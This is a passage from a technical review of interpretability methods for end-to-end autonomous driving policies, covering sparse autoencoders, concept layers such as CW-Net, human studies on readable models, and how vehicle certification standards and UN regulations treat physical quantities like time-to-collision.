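Liang and colleagues also removed parts of DriveTransformer's representation to see which parts the warning depended on. Removing the numbers that describe the policy's own motion and plan lowered the share of failures caught on the second set of routes from 68% to 41%. Removing those that describe other road users lowered it only to 63%, and removing the map hardly changed it. The warning therefore seems to depend more on the state of the plan than on any particular hazard, and a safety driver who heard it wouldn't know what to look for. The team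 say that tracing causes would need further experiments and that certification would need separate validation.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Someone using a probe has to decide beforehand what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches a layer for quantities nobody has specified. It is needed because, according to *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a policy represents far more quantities than a layer has numbers, so each number mixes parts of many quantities, and each quantity is spread over several numbers.

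The autoencoder rewrites the layer's numbers **x** as a longer or equally long list **z**, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild **x** from that list:

$$\mathbf{z} = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{TopK}(W\mathbf{x},\,k)\big),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = D\mathbf{z},\qquad \text{loss} = \lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2$$

*W* computes one value for each component. The top-k rule keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU removes any negative ones. Each column of *D* is the pattern that one component adds to the layer. Training adjusts *W* and *D* to minimize the reconstruction loss, which is the squared difference between the original numbers and the rebuilt ones.

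Suppose a layer has two numbers and the autoencoder has three components. "Car ahead" adds equally to both numbers, "red light" adds only to the first and "left turn" only to the second. In one scene, the layer holds (2.1, 1.9). If *k* is 1, the best choice is "car ahead" at 2, which rebuilds (2, 2) with a loss of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. "Red light" alone would leave a loss of 3.61. But if *k* is 2, "red light" at 2.1 and "left turn" at 1.9 rebuild the layer exactly, even if the road has no traffic light or junction. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the components correspond to anything in the scene.

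The components of a learned policy aren't labeled, so researchers usually collect the scenes in which a component is most active and look for what they have in common. To find out whether the policy uses that component, they change its value and run the rest of the network.

### The car ahead and the traffic light

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, trained sparse autoencoders on two planners that rate candidate paths, GTRS and iPad. For GTRS they chose 256 components, with 64 active at a time, and placed the autoencoder just before the network's scoring heads. GTRS has a separate head for each rule, so they could trace a component to a particular score. This is harder in iPad, which relies mainly on one overall score.

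Some components were easy to name. Several responded to a car ahead and differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. Another responded to yellow road markings at left turns. In one scene this component was highly active because a left turn was possible, but it counted against the straight path GTRS chose. An auditor who only listed the active components would have wrongly concluded that it supported that path.

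Motzkus and Bernhard measured a component's influence by replacing its value with its average over the data and recording how much each score changed. The "car ahead" components affected the time-to-collision and collision scores, as they should, and the effect was much larger for paths that would have hit the car ahead. They also affected every other score, including the one for obeying traffic lights.

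Whether a path runs a red light depends on the path and the light, not on the car in front. But cars often stop because a light is red, so a car close in front helps predict the score. Motzkus and Bernhard think GTRS learned this correlation, which is the same kind of mistake as braking whenever the dashboard light is on. It might cause harm when the car reaches a red light with nobody in front, or follows a driver who runs one. GTRS scores 0.999 out of 1 on traffic lights, so the benchmark result shows no sign of a problem. Scenes without a traffic light automatically get full marks, which raises the score and makes the fault harder to find.

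They then looked for components that did damage. One of them, number 177, lowered several scores at once, and two others were closely correlated with it. Switching off all three produced these results on the second version of the NAVSIM score:

| Measure | Autoencoder inserted | Three components switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Time-to-collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.918 | 0.972 |
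| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The unmodified GTRS, without an autoencoder, scores 0.524. Motzkus and Bernhard improved GTRS without retraining it. The new plans led to fewer collisions and left the road less often, but they also covered less distance. GTRS became more cautious, and its developers might have achieved the same effect by changing how the planner weights its scores. Motzkus and Bernhard report no comparison with reweighting the scores or with switching off three components at random.

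This kind of comparison matters because inserting an autoencoder changes the driving by itself, so an auditor who uses one is studying a slightly different policy from the one on the road. A version with 128 components rebuilt 98% of the variation in the layer, yet the overall score fell from 0.524 to 0.418. A version with 1,024 components raised the score from 0.524 to 0.552 with nothing switched off. Switching off the three components gained 0.069 over the untouched model, which is more than the 0.028 gained by inserting the larger autoencoder but less than the 0.106 lost by inserting the smaller one.

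Motzkus and Bernhard don't say what the three components stand for. They chose the components by their effect on the scores, so the repair may have worked without anyone understanding the fault. They say that naming every component is generally infeasible, and that heat maps for single components can mislead because a component may encode the weather, the lighting or the car's own speed.

The researchers' clearest finding about what iPad depends on came from removing the rear camera image. iPad's components did not change, and the researchers found no measurable influence of that camera on the output. A buyer would want to know this before trusting iPad to change lanes. Comparing the planned paths with and without the camera would probably have revealed it too.

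### Components that mostly repeat the inputs

For *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built a small planner to study. It receives one front camera image, four seconds of the car's past motion and a route intent (straight, left or right). It proposes 50 paths and picks the one it scores highest. Their autoencoder represents a layer of 384 numbers with 384 components, 24 of which are active at a time.

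Grouping components that tend to be active together produced four clusters. Two corresponded to straight driving, one slow and one fast, and the other two to left and right turns. Assigning each scene to its most active cluster recovered the route intent with 98.3% accuracy, although the grouping did not use intent.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the planner had received the intent as an input, and the autoencoder showed only that it was still there at the end. Most scenes were also straight. Judging from the accuracies for the three intents (99.8%, 92.9% and 86.4%), always answering "straight" would have been right between 78% and 89% of the time.

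Gagvani and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the components came from the camera image, using 9,000 images with each of three intents and two past motions. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation, and its combinations with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. The remaining two thirds came from intent and past motion. Components in this layer therefore give limited information about how the policy responds to what is on the road.

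To find components tied to the scene, the team used an image-editing model to turn green lights red and add stop signs and pedestrians, holding intent and past motion fixed. In one case, a red light changed the plan from continuing to stopping fully and shifted a few components strongly. They then raised such components by hand, without editing the image, and measured the change in braking. If a component rises when a light turns red and the policy uses it to stop, raising it should make the car brake.

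The effect on braking was in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation between a component's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so one explains about 3% of the variation in the other. These effects, which Gagvani and colleagues call moderate, are weak for an audit, because a component labeled "red light" would often have no effect on braking or affect it in the opposite direction.

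Faulty edits may explain part of this. In one failed example, the editor added an oddly placed stop sign, warped the scene and deleted some parked cars. All the tests were also open-loop, so they don't show how the car would drive over a whole journey with an altered component.

The team also used the components to correct the planner's ratings of its own paths, which reduced the error of the chosen path by 3.44%. The same correction using the layer's raw numbers gave 80% of that improvement, so most of the useful information was available without the autoencoder.

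### Editing the scene and recording the plan

Yang and colleagues removed pedestrians from recorded scenes, fed the images to a policy, and recorded the path it planned, all without needing access to the network's internals. An outside auditor could therefore use the same method on a policy whose maker keeps its network secret. The method also allows direct comparison of policies with different designs, which is not possible with the components found in GTRS because they have no counterparts in other networks.

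The quality of the edit matters as much here as it did for Gagvani and colleagues. Yang and colleagues cut out the pedestrian, filled the hole with generated background, and deleted the matching laser points for the one policy that used them. To check that the policies weren't responding to the patch itself, they pasted similar patches onto empty road. These patches changed the plans only 5% to 17% as much as removing a pedestrian did.

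They also examined the direction of each change. A plan that moves when a pedestrian appears hasn't necessarily become safer, so they counted a response as avoidance only if the path moved by at least half a metre and gained at least half a metre of clearance. SimLingo, a policy trained in simulation, reacted in more scenes than the other five combined, but its plan moved towards the pedestrian more often than away. Darkening the image made three of the six policies plan to drive faster, including DiffusionDrive, whose planned speed rose by 37%.

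Before testing on recordings from Singapore, the team wrote down seven predictions based on recordings from Boston, and four held. Darkening still changed the plans more than the pedestrian did, and the policies ranked in roughly the same order by how far they planned to drive and how steady their plans were. The exact values differed too much between the two cities to carry over. Fourteen frames were enough to establish the finding about darkness for every policy, but measuring how well a policy responds to danger can take hundreds of frames in which it needs to react.

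If a plan doesn't account for a pedestrian, a behavioural test can't show whether the network failed to detect the person or detected them but didn't use the information. A probe could help to separate these cases. Winter and colleagues report that Theodoridis and others have already combined probes with edited simulator images for simple spatial concepts.

### What an auditor can do with the results

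The best evidence of what a decision depended on comes from changing something and rerunning the policy. Changing the scene is usually more convincing than changing a component inside the network, because setting a component by hand can put the network into a state that no driving scene would produce. Inspecting the network's internals is more useful for suggesting which change to try. Few people would think to test whether a traffic-light score depends on the car in front, but after reading Motzkus and Bernhard, an auditor could remove that car from red-light scenes and check whether the planner still stops.

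Testing the policy on edited scenes would also give evidence about new cases, but only those the auditor thought to build. The results are samples, like those of any other test. None of these methods proves a bound on behaviour, and naming a component makes a proof easier only if someone can also prove when that component becomes active.

After a crash, an investigator could run the frozen policy on the recorded images and use probes to check whether it had predicted the other vehicle's path. If correcting that prediction fixed the plan, as in Jeon and colleagues' example, the fault probably lay in the prediction. This would restore some of the traceability of a modular stack, but with less certainty, because probes give estimates and the policy may not have used the quantity being probed.

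An auditor can't treat a list of components as complete. If no component responds to pedestrians, the information may be spread over several others or lie in the part of the layer that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Rare hazards are the most likely to be missing. If debris lies on the road in one scene out of 100,000 and the autoencoder fails completely in that scene, the failure leaves about 0.001% of the total variation unexplained. The version that Motzkus and Bernhard chose already leaves 0.49% unexplained, nearly 500 times as much. A component for debris would therefore barely reduce the average loss, so training is unlikely to produce one. Even if it did, the analysis could easily exclude it. Gagvani and colleagues left 125 of their 384 components out of the clusters because each was active in fewer than one scene in 200, too few to estimate what it tends to occur with.

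## Whether people find more faults when decisions are readable

A person still has to interpret probes, components and concept values. Doing so might help them predict what the car will do next, detect its mistakes, or judge correctly when to rely on it and when to step in. They can get one of these benefits without the others. For example, a safety driver who has watched a car stop for a cyclist ten times will correctly predict the eleventh stop, but may not know that the planner ignores cyclists and a backup system is doing the braking. Something very similar happened during the most prominent test of readable concepts in a real car.

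### A concept layer inside a working planner

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) developed the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional, and describe it in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. A revised version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in September 2026.

The planner they started from takes a list of road users, a map and a route from Motional's perception software, rather than images. One part of its neural network generates candidate paths. Another part turns the scene and each candidate into a set of learned numbers, *zᵢ*. A final layer, *R*, converts those numbers into a reward that estimates how much the path resembles human driving, and the car follows the path with the highest reward. The team had trained this planner on 80 hours of expert driving with inverse reinforcement learning, which searches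 for rewards that rank the experts' choices highest.

CW-Net replaces *R* with two new layers. A concept classifier, *C*, converts the learned numbers into probabilities for named situations, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". A new reward layer, *R′*, then scores the path from those probabilities alone:

$$r_i = R(z_i)\quad\longrightarrow\quad r'_i = R'\big(C(z_i)\big)$$

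The team froze everything before the classifier and the reward layer, then trained those two together. The classifier learned to match scenario labels in the data, and the reward layer learned to rank the original planner's chosen path above the alternatives. In closed-loop nuPlan simulations, CW-Net's driving scores differed from the original planner's by less than 1% on every measure. The original planner was competitive with the top entries in the nuPlan challenge but somewhat weak at starting from a stop.

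Kenny and colleagues call the resulting explanations causally faithful because the final choice depends only on the concept values. This is true of the choice between candidates, but the frozen network still generates the candidates. If it generates only paths on which the car stops, the car will stop whatever the concept values are.

The classifier also computes separate concept values for each candidate path. It has to, because if all the values were the same for every path, every path would get the same reward. Suppose the reward is three times "approaching stopped vehicle" plus one times "close to another vehicle":

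| Path | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to another vehicle | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Continue | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

The car stops, but the nearby-vehicle concept had no effect on that choice because it added 0.8 to both rewards. The dashboard in the test car displayed only the chosen path's values, so the driver would see 60% and 80% and might well blame the nearby vehicle. To find out which concept mattered, an auditor would need the values for the rejected paths too.

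The explanations also apply only to CW-Net. The planner it imitates may choose the same paths for other reasons, as in Rudin's COMPAS example. If Motional put the original planner back in the car, the concept readings would no longer faithfully explain the car's decisions.

### Three surprises on private ground

A safety driver sat behind the wheel during the road tests, accompanied by a support engineer and a researcher. Accounts differ on where the tests took place. Tomov (2026) writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the team collected data on a private test track and on public roads around Las Vegas. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* places the road tests on a private track and mentions Las Vegas only as the source of driving situations for online studies. According to The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed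 reasoning in autonomous cars*, a person was driving when the team recorded on public roads. The accounts are consistent if CW-Net controlled the car only on private ground, where the 2024 paper also places all its tests.

In one case, the car kept stopping shortly before a pick-up and drop-off area. The driver thought the area was the reason, but the display showed a high probability for "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. When the driver manually moved the car away from them and switched self-driving back on, the probability fell and the car set off. This is decent evidence that the parked cars were responsible, but it comes from changing the scene rather than from the design of CW-Net. For this test, the team used a variant in which the concept layer ran alongside the decision and did not feed into it, so the claim of causal faithfulness doesn't apply.

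In another case, the car reliably stopped beside a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" had peaked just before the stop, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the team removed the cone, the car stopped at the same place with a similar speed profile and similar concept readings, so the cone was not the cause. This doesn't prove that the planner had "hallucinated" a stopped vehicle, because something else still present at that spot could have made the car stop. A more direct test would be to set the concept to zero for every candidate path and recompute the choice, which this design makes easy. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net can show that a scene resembles the stopped-vehicle scenes in its training data, but not why.

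The third case involved a cyclist. The car stopped safely every time, yet "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver gradually noticed this and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds. The team later found that perception had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input features for cyclists. The planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and the car's rule-based safety system had overridden it.

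This is the strongest of the three cases, because the car's behaviour gave no hint of the fault. But a separate system triggered the braking, so the concepts did not explain it, contrary to Tomov's statement, "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it". The low reading was also ambiguous. Kenny and colleagues also suggest that there may have been too few training scenes with cyclists, or that their training method handled rare concepts badly. Either would produce the same low number in a planner that did respond to cyclists. An engineer who read the list of the planner's inputs would have found the gap without a concept display or an encounter with a cyclist.

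Without a control group, it is hard to say how much the display changed the driver's behaviour. A driver might become more cautious just from repeatedly approaching a cyclist with a researcher in the car. The team selected these cases because the explanations had proved useful, and Tomov described the planner as an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps". An auditor therefore can't infer from three successes how often the display would point to the right cause.

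### Labels that were often wrong

The 2024 paper also measured how well the concepts matched their labels on data kept out of training. Average precision was 23%, so less than a quarter of the classifier's detections were correct. Average recall was 77%, so it found about three quarters of the cases where a concept was present. The F1 score, which combines the two on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.31. If 50 of 1,000 scenes contained a stopped vehicle, a classifier with these rates would find about 39 of them and wrongly flag about 130 other scenes. For "close to cyclist", the F1 score was 0.00, so the concept was useless for detecting cyclists even before the road tests.

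The *Nature* version may do better. MIT News says the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled examples and attributes CW-Net's accuracy to the dataset's size. The Rundown notes that the supplementary results still contain classification errors.

A label that is wrong about the road can still correctly explain the planner's decision. If the planner treats an empty stretch of road as if it contained a stopped vehicle, a display that reports one exposes the fault. But the reward layer reproduced the original planner's driving to within 1% using concepts that were usually wrong when they fired, so the concept values probably carried other information about the paths. "Approaching stopped vehicle" could then mean something closer to "a path on which the car should stop". Its value would rise before every phantom stop, and the driver would learn little from it about the cause.

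### What people believed after reading an explanation

To test the effect on more people, Kenny and colleagues recreated the three road cases online for 120 participants. One group read CW-Net's explanation of each case, while the control group read a generic explanation so that both groups had about the same amount to take in. Everyone then rated how much they agreed with the driver's first, incorrect theory, such as that the cone had caused the stop.

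Average agreement was 3.37 in the group with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 in the control group. The difference, about 1.6 standard deviations, is very large for an experiment of this kind. Ratings also varied almost twice as much in the CW-Net group, so the explanations seem to have convinced some people much more than others.

However, the participants did not have to find a fault. The researchers had already identified the wrong theory and supplied an explanation that pointed to a different cause. Participants told that the car had detected a stopped vehicle would be less likely to blame a cone, whether or not the explanation was true.

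The team prepared a fourth situation but dropped it because the concept in its explanation turned out not to be the cause. Participants who read that explanation still changed their answers significantly. An incorrect explanation can therefore persuade people too, so low agreement with the driver's theory isn't evidence that participants understood the car.

The studies for the *Nature* version come closer to measuring prediction. The Rundown describes one with nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts, and another that analysed 99 people after attention checks. The second study compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. This is a fairer test than a comparison with a generic explanation, because both groups received useful information. The researchers report that concepts helped people predict the vehicle's behaviour, including during surprising events.

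A person drove the car in the 99-person study's public-road recordings, so the concepts can't have caused its movements there. They may still have helped people anticipate those movements by drawing attention to a cyclist or a stopped vehicle. That would help a safety driver, but it wouldn't explain a planner's decisions.

### Clear models and missed mistakes

The best evidence on whether readability helps people notice errors comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated what apartments in one New York neighbourhood had sold for, with help from a model that added up weighted features.

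The team varied only how they presented the model. It used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and people saw either its weights or a black box. The two versions gave almost identical predictions, and everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. Any difference between the groups therefore came from what they knew about the model and not from how good it was. The two-feature model was

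$$\text{price} = \$350{,}000\times\text{bathrooms} + \$1{,}000\times\text{square feet} - \$260{,}000$$

This is about as readable as a model can be. It also has an obvious fault, because it adds $350,000 for each extra bathroom, even in a one-bedroom apartment. The team built a test case from this fault, a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it at $1,516,000, of which $700,000 came from the second and third bathrooms.

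In the first experiment, 1,250 people either used one of the four versions or estimated prices without a model. Those with a model guessed its prediction, saw it, and then gave their own estimate. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the clear two-feature model guessed its predictions more accurately than people with the other versions guessed theirs. This is good evidence that a small, readable model helps people predict what the model will do.

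Being able to read the model's weights didn't help people catch its mistake. For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could read the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people with a black box did. A similar but less extreme apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1,190,000. There, the two groups did not differ significantly in how close they stayed to the model's price, and people with no model estimated the price better than people who had one.

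Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected two causes. The weights may have distracted people from the unusual apartment, and having just written down the model's high price may have pulled their own estimates upwards. People with a black box often guessed too low a figure for the model's prediction, apparently because they assumed that it would allow for the odd layout. The later experiments tested these ideas:

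| Experiment | People | What changed | Clear model compared with black box, three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | People corrected the mistake less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | People corrected the mistake less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before learning about the model | No significant difference |
| 4, without warning | 397 | Nobody guessed the model's prediction | People corrected the mistake less |
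| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual layout | No significant difference |

Distraction seems to have been enough to cause the problem, since the problem persisted in the fourth experiment, where nobody had written down a guess. The warning also improved estimates overall. But someone has to know that a case is unusual before they can give a warning, and the researchers knew because they had designed the apartment. They suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases. In driving, that model would have to recognise an unlit trailer or a person lying in the road as unusual.

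In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight of the model's weights were the worst at guessing its predictions and made the largest errors on ordinary apartments. This is a problem for engineered inputs and named concepts, because the best driving planners need far more than eight values.

A reviewer could make the same kind of mistake with a driving log. In the earlier example of two cars driving 15 m apart at the same speed, the log would show an infinite time-to-collision and no braking. That is consistent with a rule to brake at 2 seconds, and a reviewer who has just checked the rule might not ask whether 15 m is a safe gap. Nobody in the apartment experiments reviewed a driving log, so this is only an analogy, and trained engineers may be harder to distract than online participants. The experiments also covered only one simple model with one kind of fault.

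### Trusting the right amount

A safety driver should leave the car alone when it is driving well and intervene when it isn't. In the apartment experiments, readable weights didn't help people do either. On ordinary apartments, people would have done better to copy the model's price than to adjust it, yet those with the clear two-feature model deviated from its predictions as much as those with the eight-feature black box. On the three-bathroom apartment, where they should have ignored the model, readable weights made them follow it more.

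Participants' stated trust was a poor guide to their behavior. In the first experiment, they reported more confidence in the clear two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they followed its predictions no more closely. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence was not significant. A survey of passengers' trust in a car that explains its decisions could therefore be misleading about how they would behave in it.

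CW-Net's cyclist case is a better example of appropriate trust, because the driver became more careful in the situation where the planner was unsafe. However, The Rundown reports that, according to the researchers' project page, drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and a production display would have to avoid distracting them. At 50 km/h, a car travels 28 m during a two-second glance at a dashboard.

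### Auditors have more time than drivers

An auditor can study a log for days and rerun the policy with different inputs. In the apartment experiments, readable weights distracted participants, who judged one apartment at a time, but helped the researchers choose which apartment to test. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their unusual apartments by reading the weights to find a case where the model would give an absurd price, which they say would have been harder with a black box. Reading a decision tree likewise prompted Delfosse and colleagues to hide the opponent in Pong.

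These examples come from researchers who built the models, and no comparison group tried to find the same faults without the readable parts. But the examples suggest that readability is most likely to help an audit when reviewers are choosing what to test. The third apartment experiment also suggests an easy precaution, which is for reviewers to write down what a safe car should do in a scene before they see the policy's action or its explanation.

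Checking values one by one looks less promising. If 10 of a log's 100 concept values were wrong, reviewers who did as well as the people in Bogani and colleagues' bird task would change about three of the wrong values and between four and five of the right ones, introducing more errors than they removed.

None of these experiments measured how many faults auditors find in a driving policy. Researchers could test this by planting known faults in several policies, giving half the auditors readable features or concepts and the other half only video and planned paths, and counting the faults each group finds in the same time. If readable features raised the share of auditors who found a given fault from 40% to 60%, researchers would need about 95 people in each group to detect the difference reliably, by a standard calculation. That is far more than the nine Motional experts in CW-Net's online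 study, although the number would fall if each auditor searched for several faults. Some policies would need to have no planted fault, so that researchers could measure how often a readable but irrelevant concept leads an auditor to report a fault that isn't there.

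## What vehicle certification asks for

The main standards and regulations for certifying automated cars use physical quantities such as distance, acceleration and time-to-collision (TTC) as test conditions, as limits on how the car may move and as data that it must record. None of them requires a policy to take inputs that people can read.

### Faults, and harm without a fault

Regulations are law, while engineering standards are mostly voluntary. Manufacturers follow the standards anyway because doing so is the accepted way to show an authority or a court that they developed a car carefully.

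Two ISO standards cover different causes of harm. ISO 26262 covers harm caused by a fault, such as a memory error that corrupts a network's weights or a bug that confuses km/h with m/s. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs even though every part works as designed, such as when a detector misses an unlit trailer at dusk. EU law makes a similar distinction. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles such as robotaxis, defines "functional safety" in terms of malfunctions and "operational safety" in terms of shortcomings such as a missed detection.

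Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and how easily a person could prevent the harm. They turn the hazard into a safety goal, break the goal into requirements for each component, and link every requirement to a test. Suppose the goal is that the car must not hit a slower car ahead. In a modular stack with the toy controller from the case for engineered inputs, the planner must brake at 3 m/s² or more when TTC is 2 seconds or less, and perception must not overestimate the gap by more than a stated amount. An end-to-end policy has no output that gives the gap, so engineers can't assign the perception requirement to any part of the network and can only write a requirement for the planned path.

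The standard also recommends measuring how much of the code the tests have run. If a planner contains the rule "if TTC is below 2 seconds, brake" and no test brings TTC below 2, the coverage report shows that the braking branch never ran. A neural network's code consists mostly of multiplications and additions that run for every image, so a test on one photograph of an empty road can achieve nearly full coverage.

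ISO 26262 offers a way round this by letting engineers divide a requirement at level D, the strictest, between two sufficiently independent elements. In one permitted split, one element meets level D in full and the other needs only ordinary quality management. A company could use an opaque policy for the less demanding element and a readable safety stack for the other, which may be part of the appeal of designs like NVIDIA's in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. But if both rely on the same camera detections, they may miss the same trailer, and then they aren't independent enough to justify the split.

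Under ISO 21448, engineers look for weaknesses in the design and for the conditions that expose them, such as low sun. They then change the design or restrict where the car may drive, and test until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk from scenarios nobody has thought of. A modular stack makes weaknesses easier to find because engineers can count missed detections separately from bad plans. But the standard is just as hard to satisfy with engineered inputs as with learned ones. An object list with no field for brake lights, or a planner with no suitable inputs for cyclists, is a weakness in the design even if every number in the list is right.

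### What the newer standards add for learned components

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts this approach to machine learning in road vehicles. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is quicker to produce and less settled than a full ISO standard. Developers have to specify what the trained model must do and what its training and test data must contain, and then argue from evidence that the remaining errors are tolerable. The document treats explainability, like robustness, as one property that can support this argument.

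UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the whole safety case. Koopman, of Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting. The standard lists topics the safety case must address, including machine learning, and calls for independent assessment. It sets no pass mark for driving and prescribes no architecture, so a manufacturer may use an end-to-end network if the argument for it is sound.

A safety case for the slower-leader example might start with the claim that the car won't hit a leader that holds its speed. With a defined object list, the manufacturer can support this with two smaller claims, one about the error in the reported gap and one about the planner's braking. With an end-to-end policy, the manufacturer has to support the whole claim at once, mainly with simulation and driving. Both arguments can satisfy UL 4600, but an assessor can more easily see which assumption to challenge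 in the first.

None of these four standards makes explainability a condition of approval. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank, collects the definitions in use. It records that one ISO/IEC standard defines explainability as an AI system's property of expressing the important factors behind its results in a way that people can understand. A German specification defines interpretability as the property that a system's elements or features "can be assigned meanings". An engineered input is interpretable in this sense from the start. A written reason from a vision-language-action model meets the ISO/IEC definition only if the factors it names influenced the path.

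The ITF goes further than the standards. It recommends that designers build AI systems that can explain how specific inputs led to specific decisions, to stop known risks from recurring. This is advice to governments, and a government could follow it literally and still accept an explanation in terms of image regions.

### The cut-in rule in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads. It contains the best-known formula for TTC in vehicle law. When another vehicle cuts in ahead, the system must avoid a collision if

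$$\text{TTC}_{\text{lane intrusion}} > \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s}$$

where *v_rel* is the closing speed. The formula follows from simple braking arithmetic. If the car closes for 0.35 seconds before it brakes, it uses 0.35 × *v_rel* metres of the gap. Matching the other vehicle's speed at 6 m/s² then takes another *v_rel*²/12 metres. Dividing the sum by *v_rel* turns the distance into a TTC, which gives the right-hand side.

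| Closing speed | Smallest TTC at which the car must avoid a collision | Gap at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0.77 s | 3.8 m |
| 10 m/s | 1.18 s | 11.8 m |
| 20 m/s | 2.02 s | 40.3 m |

The duty applies only if the vehicle cutting in holds its speed and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. The regulation also specifies that TTC is measured when the outside of the intruder's nearest front tyre crosses a line 0.3 m beyond the lane marking. Without that detail, a manufacturer and a test engineer could disagree by several tenths of a second about the same manoeuvre.

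Test engineers can calculate time to collision (TTC) from the measured positions of the two vehicles. The controller doesn't have to calculate it. An end-to-end policy might brake because the side of a white van suddenly fills the image, and it complies if it avoids the van.

A controller that does use TTC can still fail. Suppose one triggers braking when TTC falls to 1 second, with the same 0.35-second delay and 6 m/s² of braking. A van cuts in at a closing speed of 10 m/s and a TTC of 1.2 seconds, so the regulation requires the car to avoid it. When TTC reaches 1 second, the gap is 10 m. The gap shrinks by 3.5 m during the delay, leaving 6.5 m, but the car needs 8.3 m to brake and hits the van at about 4.7 m/s (17 km/h). Anyone could have found the fault beforehand by reading the controller's threshold, which is a real advantage, but the certifier fails the car because of the crash.

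Besides TTC, the regulation sets a minimum following distance, which at 60 km/h is 1.6 seconds of travel, or 26.7 m. A car driving 15 m behind another, both at a steady 60 km/h, would break this rule even though its TTC is infinite. The regulators therefore used a second engineered quantity to cover the main case that TTC misses. Like TTC, it is written as a condition on where the car is and how it moves. A further requirement covers a lead car that brakes as hard as it can.

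### Physical quantities in EU law

Regulation 2022/1426 defines TTC for two simple cases. When one vehicle follows another, TTC is the gap divided by the closing speed. When paths cross, TTC is the car's distance to the other road user's line of movement, divided by the car's own speed. If the car is 20 m from a cyclist's line and travels at 10 m/s, the TTC is 2 seconds, however fast the cyclist is moving. Two-dimensional TTC would be infinite if the cyclist were about to pass just behind the car. A policy could therefore have an input labelled "TTC" that differs from the regulation's, and an assessor would need to ask which formula the engineers used.

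Other requirements limit the vehicle's acceleration. Where traffic rules don't cover this, a vehicle meant to carry standing or unbelted passengers must normally keep its combined horizontal acceleration at or below 2.4 m/s². Braking at 2 m/s² while cornering at 1.5 m/s² gives a combined 2.5 m/s², slightly over the limit. During a "minimal risk manoeuvre", which brings the vehicle to a stop in the safest possible place, it should aim to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s² unless it has a severe failure. Like the cut-in rule, these limits apply to the vehicle's movement and could be checked with an accelerometer.

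The application form deals more directly with the system's internals. The manufacturer must describe the main functions, the sensors and the safety concept, and must outline the software architecture, for which the form suggests a block diagram. A modular stack would appear in this diagram as several named blocks, while an end-to-end policy might appear as one large block between the cameras and the steering. Nothing in the form rules that out.

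The EU has amended the regulation since 2022, most recently in a consolidated version dated March 2026.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two matching texts on automated driving, Global Technical Regulation 26 (ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/139) and UN Regulation 185 (ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/137). There are two because countries approve cars in different ways. Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose parties recognise each other's approvals. The global regulation falls under a 1998 agreement, to which the United States is a party. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party to the 1998 agreement then starts its own process to take some or all of the text into national law.

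Regulation 185 isn't in force yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported an expected wait of "roughly one month", but a formal notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July starts a six-month objection period. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

According to UN News, manufacturers must:

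- run an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the driving system
- show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible
- demonstrate that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human
- monitor and report its performance after sale
- fit a recorder for safety-relevant data.

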